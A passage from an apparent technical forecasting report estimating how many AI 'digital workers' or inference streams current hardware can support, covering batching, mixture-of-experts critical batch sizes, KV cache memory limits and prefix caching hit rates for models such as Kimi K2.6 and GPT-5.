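| Davidson's ten words per second, taken literally | 13.3 | 790 |

The largest count is more than eleven times the smallest, so the choice of anchor matters as much as a tenfold error in the number of chips. A better hardware estimate will not remove this difference.

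The rack runs all day, while a person works for about eight hours, so over a full day the rack matches three times as many people as the table shows. Davidson's figure of 300,000 copies of GPT-4 is a count at one moment, so it leaves out this further factor of three. Other estimates include it, and anyone comparing two estimates has to check whether each one does.

Words per second don't measure how much work gets done. A programmer may think for an hour and change one line, and a model may write 50,000 words of reasoning before making the same change. Counting the tokens a model needs to finish a task avoids this problem, but it works only for tasks the model can already do.

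### Epoch AI's seven million digital workers

In October 2025, Epoch AI used both kinds of conversion to estimate how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy. The estimate applies only to tasks that AI could already perform, so it doesn't mean OpenAI could replace that many employees.

Epoch AI inferred from press reports that OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.1 million H100s and used 44 percent of it, the equivalent of 480,000 H100s, to run models. It assumed an arithmetic utilisation of 5 to 30 percent and arrived at about 10²⁵ operations per day. At the H100's 8-bit peak of 2 petaFLOP/s, that many chips would perform about 8 × 10²⁵ operations per day, so Epoch AI's figure corresponds to a utilisation of about 12 percent.

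The next step is to convert operations into tokens. OpenAI hasn't published the size of GPT-5, but Epoch AI guessed that it has 50 to 300 billion active parameters. At that size, each token takes 100 to 600 billion operations, and the fleet can process somewhere between 10 and 100 trillion tokens per day. Epoch AI also made an estimate from usage. ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens per message, plus a quarter for companies that use the model through its API, that makes 20 trillion tokens per day. Combining the two estimates gave a median of about 19 trillion.

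Epoch AI then divided the 19 trillion tokens by the number of tokens in a person's working day, which it estimated in two ways. At 380 words per minute, eight hours of thinking come to about 240,000 tokens, so the total would equal the work of 80 million people. The second estimate uses software tasks from METR. GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, so a working day takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and the total would equal the work of 2.4 million to 24 million people. Epoch AI's combined median is 7 million people, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

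The top of that interval is 750 times the bottom, so the estimate is very uncertain. The result may also be too high. Epoch AI doesn't separate the tokens that GPT-5 reads from those it writes, and the 10²⁵ operations have to cover both. It prices the METR task tokens at the output rate. If input makes up most of the 19 trillion tokens while the task figures count only output, the result is several times too high.

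Epoch AI compares its result with an older method, which divides the available computing power by that of a human brain. Spread over a day, 10²⁵ operations are about 1.2 × 10²⁰ per second. At 10¹⁵ per second for each brain, which is also Bio Anchors' central value, OpenAI's chips could run only about 100,000 workers. (Epoch AI describes this as 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but 7 million divided by 100,000 is 70.)

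The brain method gives fewer workers because it assumes each one needs far more computing. The operations it assigns to one second of brain activity would be enough for GPT-5 to process between 1,700 and 10,000 tokens. By Epoch AI's median, a digital worker uses 2.7 million tokens in a working day, or about 94 per second over eight hours. The brain method also counts computing for all 24 hours, and counting only the eight working hours would by itself raise its estimate to about 350,000 workers. If human-level work requires as much computing as a brain performs, the lower count is the better guide to future systems. For the software tasks that GPT-5 already completes, the higher count is better supported, because we know roughly how many tokens those tasks took.

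Two other estimates give similar totals but use different units. Milkweed calculates from prices that half an hour on an H100 does the work of one expert hour, again on tasks that models can already do. The 4 million H100 equivalents that NVIDIA had sold by the end of 2024 would then do the work of 8 million people at any moment. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support*, a post on a personal blog, gives 6.8 million for the whole world in early 2026. Its "digital employee" is a stream that generates 100 tokens per second without pause, so the estimate is a count of streams. At 35 tokens per second per stream, the same throughput would give about 19 million.

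Epoch AI's 7 million, by contrast, are eight-hour working days from one company's chips. Spread over 24 hours, they equal about 2.3 million people working at any moment, or nearly five per H100 equivalent, compared with Milkweed's two. These estimates are reasonably close given how rough both calculations are.

### Models that think for longer

Developers can often make a model more capable by letting it generate more tokens before it answers. *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this could make the first human-level AI workers scarce. In the post's example, the first AIs to match top experts cost $3,000 an hour, ten times as much as a $300-an-hour human. A leading company with $15 million of computing per hour could run 5,000 of them. Each works about four times as many hours a week as a person, so together they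 equal 20,000 people. Forecasts such as Karnofsky's and Davidson's imply tens or hundreds of millions of human equivalents.

The inputs are guesses, as the post states, and the tenfold figure for token use was chosen only to give a concrete example, with no evidence to support it. The argument is still sound, because the same hardware finishes fewer tasks if each task takes more tokens.

It is less clear how long the scarcity would last. The post estimates that efficiency has recently improved about 20-fold per year, based on GPT-4o mini, which came out about a year and a half after GPT-4 and was roughly 100 times cheaper. Even at 50-fold per year, going from 20,000 human equivalents to a million would take a year. In the comments, the post's author guesses that the scarcity would last three months or less. At 50-fold per year, 20,000 would grow to only about 53,000 in three months, so this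 guess requires much faster progress, presumably from the AIs' own research.

Epoch AI's task-based conversion accounts for this objection, though Epoch doesn't discuss it by name. If a model thinks ten times longer about each task, it needs ten times as many tokens to do a day's work, so the same number of streams equals a tenth as many workers. The conversion from human thinking speed doesn't adjust for this and would still give 80 million.

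The difference is already large for GPT-5. At Aschenbrenner's 100 tokens per minute, an hour of human work equals 6,000 tokens, and GPT-5 used 17 to 170 times as many on METR's hour-long tasks. A forecaster who counts tokens per task must still guess how many a future model will need. The GPT-5 figures also come only from software tasks. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens for translation than a person's thinking time would suggest, so the same fleet could equal many more translators than programmers.

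## Find how many streams should share one copy of the weights

A rack running Kimi K2.6 can serve 26 streams if each one has its own copy of the weights, while the FLOP bound allows 321,000. Batching accounts for most of that gap. When streams share each read of the weights, an extra stream adds almost no time until the arithmetic for all of them takes longer than reading the weights.

### The step-time model

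Erdil starts with the simplest case, a dense model on a single chip, with texts so short that we can ignore attention and the KV cache. Suppose the model has N parameters of p bytes each, and the chip has a memory bandwidth of B bytes per second and a peak of C operations per second. For a batch of b streams,

step time = the larger of (p × N ÷ B) and (2 × N × b ÷ C)

chip-seconds per token = step time ÷ b

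The expression p × N ÷ B is the time it takes to read the weights, which is the same for any number of streams. The other expression is the time for the arithmetic, which grows with each stream. The model uses the larger of the two times, and not their sum, because a chip can fetch the weights for one layer while it calculates another. The times are equal at the critical batch size:

b* = p × C ÷ (2 × B)

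Adding streams lowers the cost per token without slowing any of them until there are b* streams. After that, each added stream slows all the others and leaves the cost per token unchanged. Erdil concludes that an operator with more than b* requests should spread them over several replicas.

The weights of a dense model with 70 billion parameters at 8 bits fill 70 GB on one H100, and reading them at 3.35 TB/s takes 20.9 milliseconds. The chip's 8-bit peak is 1,979 trillion operations per second, according to DataCrunch's *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 for AI Training and Inference*, so the arithmetic for one token takes 0.07 milliseconds. The critical batch size is 295. The table uses Erdil's price of $2 per hour for the chip.

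| Streams in the batch | Step time | Tokens per second, each stream | Tokens per second, whole chip | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.9 ms | 48 | 48 | $11.61 |
| 10 | 20.9 ms | 48 | 480 | $1.16 |
| 100 | 20.9 ms | 48 | 4,800 | $0.12 |
| 295 | 20.9 ms | 48 | 14,100 | $0.04 |
| 1,000 | 70.7 ms | 14 | 14,100 | $0.04 |

A user whose stream runs alone gets the same speed as a user in a batch of 295 and pays 295 times as much. Going on to 1,000 streams saves nothing, and each stream falls well below the 35 tokens per second that users expect. (This particular chip could not hold 295 conversations of any length, because the weights leave only 10 GB for all their KV caches.)

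The step-time model assumes that reading and arithmetic overlap perfectly, which makes it most optimistic at b*. If they did not overlap at all, a batch of 295 would reach half the chip's maximum throughput, and a batch three times as large would reach three quarters of it. Reiner Pope, chief executive of the chip start-up MatX, says in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Reiner Pope* (2026) that operators usually choose a batch somewhat larger than b*, perhaps double or triple, because real hardware is less efficient than this kind of calculation implies.

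Users don't have to wait for a batch to fill. Pope compares the server to a train that leaves every 20 milliseconds, full or not, so a request that just misses one step joins the next.

The parameter count N does not appear in the formula for b*, so a dense model of 7 billion parameters has the same critical batch size as one of 700 billion. Precision usually cancels too, because halving the bytes per weight doubles the chip's peak arithmetic rate. The number of chips in a replica doesn't matter either, since extra chips speed up memory reads and arithmetic equally. Finn's *Inference Arithmetic* also gets 295 for a 70-billion-parameter model, using hardware figures that match two H100s.

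The remaining factor is the chip's ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth. The critical batch size for a dense model is 156 on NVIDIA's A100, the generation before the H100, and about 312 on a GB200. *How To Scale Your Model* gives 240 for Google's TPUs at 16 bits, and Pope gives around 300 for most GPUs. The figure roughly doubled from the A100 to the H100 and has hardly changed since, although Pope describes it as reasonably stable since the A100.

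### Mixture-of-experts models need many more streams

In a mixture-of-experts model, a large batch makes the chips read all the experts, but each token uses only a few of them. The reading time depends on the total parameters and the arithmetic on the active ones, so the critical batch size rises by the ratio of the two:

critical batch size = (p × C ÷ 2B) × (total parameters ÷ active parameters)

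A mixture-of-experts model needs a larger batch than a dense model because each expert receives only some of the tokens. Chugh's *MoE Decoding Is Two Different Workloads* describes an example from a ByteDance paper, in which an A100 serves Mixtral 8x22B, a model that sends each token to two of its eight experts. A dense model would reach the chip's peak with a batch of 156. In Mixtral, that batch gives each expert only 39 tokens on average, so the expert layers run at 25 percent of the peak. They would need about 620 streams to reach the peak.

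Kimi K2.6 has 31.25 times as many total parameters as active ones, so it needs 312 × 31.25, or about 9,800 streams per rack. This figure is an average over the whole model. Each routed expert receives one token in 48, so the expert layers alone would need 15,000 streams, while the weights that every token uses need only 312. The original release of the model, which multiplies at the 16-bit rate, stops gaining throughput from more streams at about 2,400, but only because its maximum throughput is a quarter as high.

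It would be easy to mistake 9,800 for the largest number of streams the rack can run. In fact it is the smallest batch that gives the throughput assumed by the FLOP bound, about 11 million tokens per second. At that batch size a step takes 0.87 milliseconds, so each stream would receive about 1,150 tokens per second, which is 33 times what users need. If we slow the streams down to 35 tokens per second and add more of them, we are back at 321,000. (No real rack gets through a step that quickly, partly because the chips have to exchange data in every layer.)

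The number of streams needed to fill the rack depends on how the operator divides it. A single replica spread over all 72 chips needs 9,800. With eighteen replicas of four chips, each replica reads its own copy of the weights and needs its own 9,800 streams, so the rack needs 176,000. Each stream would then run at 64 tokens per second. The single replica reaches the same full-rack throughput with far fewer streams. Four chips also don't have enough memory for 9,800 KV caches.

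Published thresholds for other models need checking before use. Pope's example is DeepSeek V3, a mixture-of-experts model. He takes 32 of its 256 experts as active, a ratio of 8, and concludes that a batch needs two to three thousand streams. The Dwarkesh Podcast flashcards for the episode repeat the calculation and give 2,400. But Pope also says that the model has about 700 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, a ratio of 19. His formula then gives a threshold of about 5,700 streams.

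In *LatentMoE*, Elango, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) make an error in the other direction. They calculate that on GB200 chips, each expert of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B needs at least 1,418 tokens per step before arithmetic becomes the limit, but their formula counts every 4-bit value as a whole byte. At half a byte, the threshold is 434 tokens per expert, or about 6,900 streams, since each token goes to 8 of 128 experts. The per-expert figure is above 312 because they also count the movement of activations. They say that services which must respond quickly typically send each expert a few hundred tokens, well below their threshold. Most such services would still be below the corrected threshold, though some would be close.

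Operators may also choose to stay far below the critical size. When Erdil includes the time that chips spend exchanging data, which grows with the batch, his model gives a batch of 247 for DeepSeek V3 on 54 H100s, less than a twentieth of the critical size. The result assumes that customers will pay a lot for speed, so it describes a fast commercial service. It isn't an estimate of how many streams the same chips could run if the operator wanted as many copies as possible.

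### Small batches read only some of the experts

The calculation so far assumes that every step reads all the experts. In a small batch, some experts receive no tokens, and the chips can leave their weights in memory. If a layer has N experts (N now stands for experts), each token uses k of them, and the router chooses evenly and independently, the expected number of experts read is

N × (1 − (1 − k ÷ N)^b)

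Oncescu, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Opportunistic Expert Activation* that for Qwen3 this gives 82 of 128 experts at a batch of 16, compared with 8 for a single stream. They also timed the 30-billion-parameter version on an H100 and found that the expert layers took longer as more experts were used.

The next table applies the formula to Kimi K2.6. The model's total and active parameter counts imply that every token uses the same 11 billion or so parameters and that the rest belong to the 384 routed experts.

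| Streams | Experts read per layer | Weights read per step | Weights read per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 16 GB | 16 GB |
| 10 | 73 | 100 GB | 10 GB |
| 32 | 188 | 248 GB | 7.8 GB |
| 100 | 337 | 440 GB | 4.4 GB |
| 300 | 383 | 499 GB | 1.7 GB |
| 1,000 | 384 | 500 GB | 0.5 GB |
| 9,800 | 384 | 500 GB | 0.05 GB |

Going from one stream to 100 reduces the weights read per token by a factor of less than four, compared with a factor of 100 in a dense model. Most of the benefit comes beyond 100 streams, when the chips are already reading nearly all the experts and a new stream adds almost no reading.

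The formula is only a rough guide, because routers don't choose experts quite evenly or independently. *XShare* (2026) reports that a batch of 32 uses 62 percent of all experts and a batch of 64 uses 95 percent. If a batch of 32 uses 62 percent, the formula gives only 86 percent for a batch of 64.

Oncescu and colleagues sped up small batches by having each token keep its few most important experts and otherwise use experts that the chip is already loading for other tokens. At a batch of 16, this reduced the time spent in the expert layers by 39 percent for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 15 percent for the 235-billion one, with no statistically significant loss of accuracy. The method helps little in a large service, where nearly every expert is in use at every step.

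Adhinarayanan and Jayasena (2026), researchers at AMD, argue in *The qs Inequality* that mixture-of-experts models are often less efficient to run than a dense model of equal quality. They multiply s, the share of experts each token uses, by q, the size of an equally good dense model divided by the size of the mixture-of-experts model's active part. If the product is below 1, the mixture-of-experts model reads more expert weights per token than the dense model reads in the corresponding layers. Pope takes nearly the opposite view, that fewer active parameters are a pure gain, at least in computing time and bandwidth, for an operator with enough users to keep increasing the batch.

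Both can be right, because they apply to different batch sizes. For Kimi K2.6, s is 8 ÷ 384, or 0.021. If q is 5, the product is about 0.1, so the model reads roughly ten times as much in these layers as a dense equivalent would. But the dense equivalent would have 160 billion parameters and need five times the arithmetic per token, which limits a rack to 2.25 million tokens per second. Kimi K2.6 exceeds that rate at about 1,950 streams. It also generates more than the dense model below about eight streams, because it reads so few experts that each step takes less time than reading the whole dense model. Between 8 and 1,950 streams, the dense model would generate more.

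This range depends on q, and the value of 5 is a guess. Adhinarayanan and Jayasena calculate 3.7 and 5.3 from two older models with 1.3 billion and 350 million active parameters, and these values may not hold for a model as large as Kimi K2.6. Also, their main results are for long contexts, where experts take up memory that KV caches need, so the batch can't grow as large as Pope's argument requires.

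### Adding the input tokens

The figures so far leave out the work of processing input. Epoch AI includes that work, using the standard request of 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. It finds that a rack running Kimi K2.6 stops gaining from larger batches at about 870 streams, less than a tenth of 9,800.

Epoch AI's calculation assumes that the server uses *chunked prefill*. The arithmetic units are mostly idle during decode, so the server uses them to process the input of the next requests, one chunk at a time. Because arithmetic and data movement overlap, Epoch AI adds up the time for each across a batch and takes the larger total as the time the batch needs.

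The arithmetic for one request on a full rack at its peak comes to the following:

| Work for one request | Time |
|---|---|
| Multiplying 8,000 input tokens by the weights | 0.71 ms |
| Attention for the input tokens | 0.18 to 0.36 ms |
| Multiplying 1,000 output tokens by the weights | 0.09 ms |
| Attention for the output tokens | 0.19 ms |
| Total | 1.17 to 1.34 ms |

The lower figure for input attention assumes that each token attends to 4,000 earlier tokens, the average for an input of 8,000. The higher figure assumes that every token attends to the full 8,000. Epoch AI rounds the arithmetic time for prefill to 1 millisecond, which is consistent with either figure.

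For data movement, the rack reads the 500 GB of weights once for prefill and once for each of the 1,000 decode steps, which takes about 869 milliseconds for the whole batch. It also has to read each stream's KV cache at every decode step, which adds about 0.5 milliseconds per request. For a batch of b requests, Epoch AI arrives at

arithmetic = 1.5 × b milliseconds

data movement = 869 + 0.5 × b milliseconds

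and the two are equal at 869 requests.

Epoch AI's derivation has two slips. It gives the arithmetic for decode as 0.3 milliseconds per stream for each step, but this is the time for all 1,000 steps, and one step takes 0.3 microseconds. The final formula then uses 0.5 milliseconds for decode instead of 0.3. With 0.3, the arithmetic takes 1.3 milliseconds per request and the crossover moves to about 1,090 streams. With unrounded figures, it falls between 1,050 and 1,340, depending on how we count the attention for the input. A forecaster can reasonably use 1,000 but shouldn't rely on a more precise figure.

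The crossover falls from 9,800 to 870 because each request now needs far more arithmetic. If we count only the weights and the output tokens, each stream adds 0.09 milliseconds of arithmetic, so it takes 9,800 streams before the arithmetic takes as long as the 868 milliseconds the rack spends reading weights during decode. At Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic per request, about 580 requests would be enough. The KV cache raises the crossover to 870 because each request also adds half a millisecond of reading.

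The critical batch size is lower because each request takes more work, which also reduces the rack's capacity. Its maximum throughput falls from 11 million output tokens per second to 667,000 by Epoch AI's figures, or to between 740,000 and 860,000 by the unrounded figures. At 35 tokens per second per stream, the rack can run about 19,000 to 24,500 streams, compared with the FLOP bound of 321,000. Together, the 19,000 streams generate the same amount of text as 870 streams running at 767 tokens per second each.

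These totals depend on how well prefill and decode overlap. If the server finished all prefill before decoding, a batch of 870 would take about 2.2 seconds instead of 1.3, and throughput would fall to 400,000 tokens per second. Epoch AI notes that the overlap works cleanly only when the chips multiply tokens by weights. Attention has to run separately because each request has its own KV cache, though at 8,000 tokens the loss is small. Speculative decoding lowers the critical batch size because the model checks several tokens per stream each time it reads the weights.

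Reused prompts can remove the crossover. If 80 percent of the input is already in a cache, as Epoch AI assumes for programmers, the arithmetic per request falls to about 0.48 milliseconds, while reading the KV cache takes about 0.52 milliseconds. The arithmetic then takes less time than the data movement at every batch size, and throughput keeps rising slowly with the batch until memory runs out. The two times are so close that small changes in the assumptions would restore the crossover, but at a much larger batch than 870.

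### What a small deployment pays

At 19,000 streams per rack, each GB200 chip supports about 265 streams. A single stream of Kimi K2.6 running alone would normally take up four chips, about a thousand times as much hardware as a stream in a full rack. Pope likewise says that the economics can be a thousand times worse without batching. The lone stream could run much faster than 35 tokens per second, which is worth something to an impatient user, but it would be nowhere near a thousand times faster.

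With 100 streams on the four chips, each stream still takes up about eleven times as much hardware as in the full rack. A company that runs a large model on its own machines for a few dozen employees is in this position, as is a laboratory testing an unreleased model with a small team. A forecaster who estimates their costs from a large provider's price per token will get a figure that is far too low.

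The first copy requires four chips, which can also run the next hundred copies. A forecast that scales chips in proportion to copies will therefore overestimate the chips needed to go from one copy to 100, even if it is accurate for going from one million to two million.

A large replica needs a lot of traffic to stay full. Pope estimates that one system needs about 128,000 tokens per second (2,000 streams at 64 steps a second), and says this is about a thousandth of the traffic Google announced for its Gemini models last year. With the ratio of 19 for DeepSeek V3, it needs about 365,000 tokens per second. A leading AI company can easily supply either amount. But it usually serves several models, and streams can share a read only if they use the same weights. A company with ten models of this size has to fill ten separate batches, and the less popular models may cost far more per stream than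 the main one.

An operator with too little traffic can ask customers to wait. Finn, whose company Doubleword sells such a service, explains that a provider that doesn't have to answer immediately can collect requests and run them in much larger batches. This suits jobs such as processing documents overnight, but it helps much less when an agent needs the result of one request before it can send the next.

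## Check how context length limits the batch

The streams in a batch share each read of the weights, but each stream needs its own KV cache, so every added stream takes up more memory and gives the chips more to read at each decode step. This extra load is small when texts are short, but with the long texts that agents work on, the caches can take up many times more memory than the weights.

### The size of a cache

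Most models store several pairs of keys and values for each token in every layer, one pair for each *KV head*, so

cache bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per value

Meta's dense model Llama 2 70B has 80 layers and 8 KV heads, with 128 dimensions per head. Its KV cache therefore takes 327,680 bytes per token at 16 bits. At 8 bits, it takes 164 KB per token, or 1.34 GB for a stream with 8,192 tokens of context. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) uses Llama 2 70B's public layout to estimate memory needs at Microsoft, whose production models are confidential.

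The size of the cache limits the batch through memory capacity and through bandwidth:

streams that fit = (memory − weights) ÷ cache per stream

reading time per step = (weights + streams × cache per stream) ÷ bandwidth

Engineers often use the capacity formula alone. Dborin (2025), in *Behind the Stack, Ep 2*, applies it to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on an 80 GB chip. The weights take 16 GB, and the remaining 64 GB can hold about 492,000 tokens, enough for 49 users with 10,000 tokens each. Dborin warns that practical details, such as how the software divides up memory, can shift the real limit by 10 to 30 percent.

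The capacity formula gives a much worse result for the dense 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits on one H100. The weights leave 10 GB of memory, enough for seven streams. Eight H100s have 640 GB in total and need only one copy of the weights between them, so they can hold 424 streams. The table assumes 8-bit caches and the same $2 per chip-hour as before.

| | Streams | Weights read per step | Caches read per step | Step time | Tokens per second, each chip | Cost per million output tokens |
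|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One H100, memory full | 7 | 70 GB | 9 GB | 23.7 ms | 295 | $1.88 |
| Eight H100s | 295 | 70 GB | 396 GB | 17.4 ms | 2,120 | $0.26 |
| Eight H100s, memory full | 424 | 70 GB | 569 GB | 23.8 ms | 2,220 | $0.25 |
| Eight H100s, ignoring caches | 295 | 70 GB | none | 2.6 ms | 14,100 | $0.04 |

If we ignore the caches, the critical batch size for this model is 295. A batch of that size fits easily on eight chips, but reading the weights and caches takes 17.4 milliseconds and multiplying by the weights takes 2.6, so arithmetic utilisation is about 15 percent. Filling the rest of the memory with streams raises throughput by 5 percent, because most of each step is spent reading caches.

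A larger batch would not help, even with unlimited memory. Each extra stream adds 0.05 milliseconds of reading and about 0.01 milliseconds of arithmetic, so reading takes longer than arithmetic at any batch size. For this model on H100s, this holds at any context longer than about 1,500 tokens. Erdil likewise concludes that bandwidth limits decode for the Llama models and Mistral Large 2 at long contexts, whatever the batch size.

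Whether memory capacity or bandwidth limits the batch first depends on the stream speed. An H100 needs about 24 milliseconds to read its whole memory once, so Erdil points out that capacity no longer limits the batch above roughly 41 tokens per second, because the chip doesn't have time to read everything it could hold. A GB200 rack can read its full memory about 43 times per second. At 35 tokens per second, capacity is therefore the tighter limit on both. A GB300 rack has 20.7 TB of memory but no more bandwidth than a GB200 rack, so at that speed it can read only 16.5 TB per step. The remaining 4 TB are useful only for the caches of waiting sessions.

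### How newer models shrink the cache

In the original design of attention, every attention head had its own keys and values. Llama 2 70B has 64 heads, so its cache would be eight times as large under that design. A single stream with 8,192 tokens would take 10.7 GB, more than an H100 has left after loading the weights.

*Grouped-query attention* lets several heads share one set of keys and values, in this case eight heads per set. The chips also do more arithmetic per byte they read, since all eight heads use it. Erdil calculates that without grouping, attention over a long text can't reach 1 percent of an NVIDIA chip's peak arithmetic rate. By the same formula, groups of eight raise the limit to only about 3 percent on an H100. Erdil estimates that removing the bottleneck would take groups of around 100, while the Llama models and Mistral Large 2 have groups of 4 to 12.

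Mistral Large 2 has 123 billion parameters and stores 360 KB of cache per token at 16 bits, so at a context of 100,000 tokens the chips read 36 GB of cache for every token they generate. Erdil estimates that this reading alone costs $6.06 per million output tokens when an H100 costs $2 per hour. Once more than seven streams share a batch, the caches take longer to read than the weights.

*Multi-head latent attention* (MLA) stores one compressed vector per token in each layer, from which the model can reconstruct the keys and values of all its heads. DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2.6 use it. At 8 bits, Kimi K2.6 needs 35 KB per token with MLA, compared with about 1 MB if it stored separate keys and values for each of its 64 heads.

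| Model layout, with 8-bit caches | Cache per token | Cache for 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, if every head had its own keys and values | 1,311 KB | 168 GB |
| Llama 2 70B, grouped-query attention | 164 KB | 21 GB |
| Mistral Large 2, grouped-query attention | 180 KB | 23 GB |
| Kimi K2.6, MLA | 35 KB | 4.5 GB |

MLA also adds to Kimi K2.6's attention arithmetic during decode, because the heads then work directly on the compressed vectors, which are longer than ordinary keys. Erdil finds that models with MLA often become limited by attention arithmetic at contexts as short as 10,000 tokens. But for Kimi K2.6 on a GB200 rack at its theoretical peak, reading the caches takes nearly three times as long as the attention arithmetic in decode, although speculative decoding narrows that gap.

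Lower precision shrinks the cache in any of these designs. Going from 16 to 8 bits halves it, and going to 4 bits halves it again, at some risk to output quality. Dborin says that operators compress caches less often than weights, and that decoding can slow down unless the software converts the numbers back efficiently.

With *sparse attention*, the model attends to only some of the earlier tokens. DeepSeek's V3.2, released in late 2025, uses a small scoring component to pick 2,048 earlier tokens for each new one. At a context of 128,000 tokens, the main attention step then reads less than 2 percent of the cache. But the server still has to store all of it, because the next token may need a different selection. This design therefore relaxes the bandwidth limit but not the capacity limit. In OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, half of the layers attend to only the last 128 tokens. The server can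 discard older entries in those layers, which relaxes both limits.

The companies behind the largest closed models rarely publish their cache layouts. A forecaster who assumed Llama's layout for a model that uses MLA would underestimate the number of long streams that fit in memory by a factor of nearly five.

### Kimi K2.6 at three context lengths

A GB200 rack has 12.9 TB of memory left after storing the weights of Kimi K2.6. If we count each request at its average length, halfway through its 1,000-token answer, the rack can hold the caches for about 43,000 requests with 8,000 input tokens or about 2,900 requests with 128,000.

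The table compares these limits with the number of streams that the rack's compute allows at 35 tokens per second if the rack has to process the whole input of every request. The last two columns cover all 48,000 GB200 and GB300 racks that Epoch AI counts, and use its theoretical throughput estimate after it lowered the estimate to match benchmarks on real hardware.

| Input tokens per request | Caches that fit in a rack | Streams per rack that the arithmetic allows | Epoch AI's fleet output, tokens per second | Fleet streams at 35 tokens per second |
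|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 43,000 | 24,000 | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 | 14,000 | 6,200 | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 | 2,900 | 480 | 500 million | 14 million |

The longest requests have 16 times as much input as the shortest, but the fleet's output falls by a factor of 40. The cause is prefill rather than memory, which could hold six times as many caches as the arithmetic can serve. On a rack at its theoretical peak, the arithmetic for one request with 128,000 input tokens takes about 60 milliseconds, of which 57 are for prefill and 3 are for generating the 1,000 output tokens. Most of the prefill time goes on attention, whose total arithmetic grows with the square of the input length.

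The chips must thus process an entire novel-length text for every 1,000 tokens of output. That is realistic for someone who uploads a long document and asks one question. But Epoch AI intends the profile to represent agents, which usually add a little to a text that the chips have already processed. Epoch AI acknowledges that it treats each request as a single turn for simplicity.

### Reusing earlier context

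*Prefix caching* means reusing the stored KV cache of text that matches the start of a new request. The *hit rate* is the share of input tokens that the server takes from stored caches.

Prefix caching needs an exact match from the first token onwards, because the stored keys and values of each token depend on everything before it. If an agent's software puts the current time at the top of each prompt, the server must process the whole prompt again at every call. *Irminsul* (2026), a proposal for reusing text that has moved to a new position, measured how much ordinary prefix caching misses in public records of agents at work. It reports that 12 to 24 percent of unique content could be reused across sessions, but only 4.6 percent in a set of coding tasks.

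Prefix caching works well for coding agents. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers about 4,300 sessions that 43 developers ran in Claude Code and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, between September 2025 and June 2026. In the median call, the model took 119,000 tokens from the cache, processed 875 new ones and wrote 214. The cache hit rate across all sessions was 95.7 percent. *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* (Huang and Liu, 2026) cites a study of GitHub Copilot in which the rate averaged 90 percent while an agent worked on a user's request.

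Other uses have much lower rates. Arya and colleagues analysed more than 121 million model calls from four Microsoft products, recorded in mid-2026.

| Workload | Hit rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code and Codex | 95.7% | Zhu and colleagues |
| GitHub Copilot, within one user request | 90% | Cited by Huang and Liu |
| Microsoft's Deep Research agent | 80% | Arya and colleagues |
| Microsoft's enterprise assistant | 51% | Arya and colleagues |
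| Microsoft's coding agent (counted differently) | 50% | Arya and colleagues |
| Microsoft's enterprise chat | 27% | Arya and colleagues |

Much of the difference comes from the number of calls in a session, since the first call has little to reuse. The median session has 13 calls in Deep Research and three in enterprise chat. The highest figure comes from developers using the tools in their own research, often in very long sessions, so it is probably too high for agents in general. A rate of 80 to 95 percent seems reasonable for agents that make dozens of calls on one task, but a forecaster should assume much less for chat.

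### What a 90 percent hit rate changes

At a hit rate of 90 percent, a request with 128,000 input tokens has 12,800 new ones. Multiplying them by the weights takes a tenth of the original time. Attention work falls less, to 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent of the original, because the new tokens come at the end of the text and each attends to nearly all of it. The next table repeats the calculation for several hit rates, again for a rack at its theoretical peak.

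| Hit rate | New input tokens | Prefill arithmetic per request | All arithmetic per request | Output tokens per second, whole rack | Streams at 35 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 128,000 | 56.9 ms | 59.8 ms | 16,700 | 480 |
| 50% | 64,000 | 39.8 ms | 42.8 ms | 23,400 | 670 |
| 80% | 25,600 | 18.7 ms | 21.6 ms | 46,300 | 1,300 |
| 90% | 12,800 | 9.8 ms | 12.7 ms | 78,600 | 2,200 |
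| 95.7% | 5,500 | 4.3 ms | 7.3 ms | 123,000 | 2,900 |

At 90 percent, prefill falls by a factor of nearly six and the rack's output rises by a factor of 4.7. In the last row, memory replaces arithmetic as the limit. The rack's memory is full at 2,900 streams, and reading all their caches takes longer than the arithmetic.

The 90 percent row is the closest to real coding agents, even though Zhu and colleagues measured a higher hit rate. Their agents made many short calls, so they sent 294 input tokens for each output token, against 128 in Epoch AI's profile. After reuse, the servers still processed 2.34 billion input tokens for 187 million output tokens, a ratio of 12.5. Epoch AI's profile has a ratio of 12.8 at 90 percent. This ratio of processed input to output is better to use in a forecast than the hit rate, because agents with a high hit rate can also send a lot of repeated input.

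For the whole fleet, a 90 percent hit rate would raise the estimate from 500 million tokens per second to roughly 2 billion, or about 57 million streams. The gain could be three to five times, depending on how well the chips overlap attention with other work and how close they come to their full bandwidth. Epoch AI estimates that software engineers could demand between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second if all daily users of AI used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, and it expects the chips to struggle to meet that demand at the longest context. However, it assumes that 80 percent of input is cached when it converts Apple's token budgets into demand, but assumes no reuse when it calculates supply. If both calculations included reuse, the fleet could meet the middle of the demand range, but not the top.

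### Where the caches wait

A high hit rate requires the server to keep caches while nobody is using them. Arya and colleagues found that in Deep Research sessions, models were running for only 5.6 percent of the time that caches would need to be kept. Keeping every open session's cache at its largest size would take about 502 TB with the Llama 2 layout at 16 bits, which is the memory of 37 GB200 racks. With Kimi K2.6's smaller cache, it would take about four racks. Dropping caches after an hour without use cuts the requirement by a factor of 3.6 and raises the share of calls that must reprocess their context only from 4.07 to 4.53 percent.

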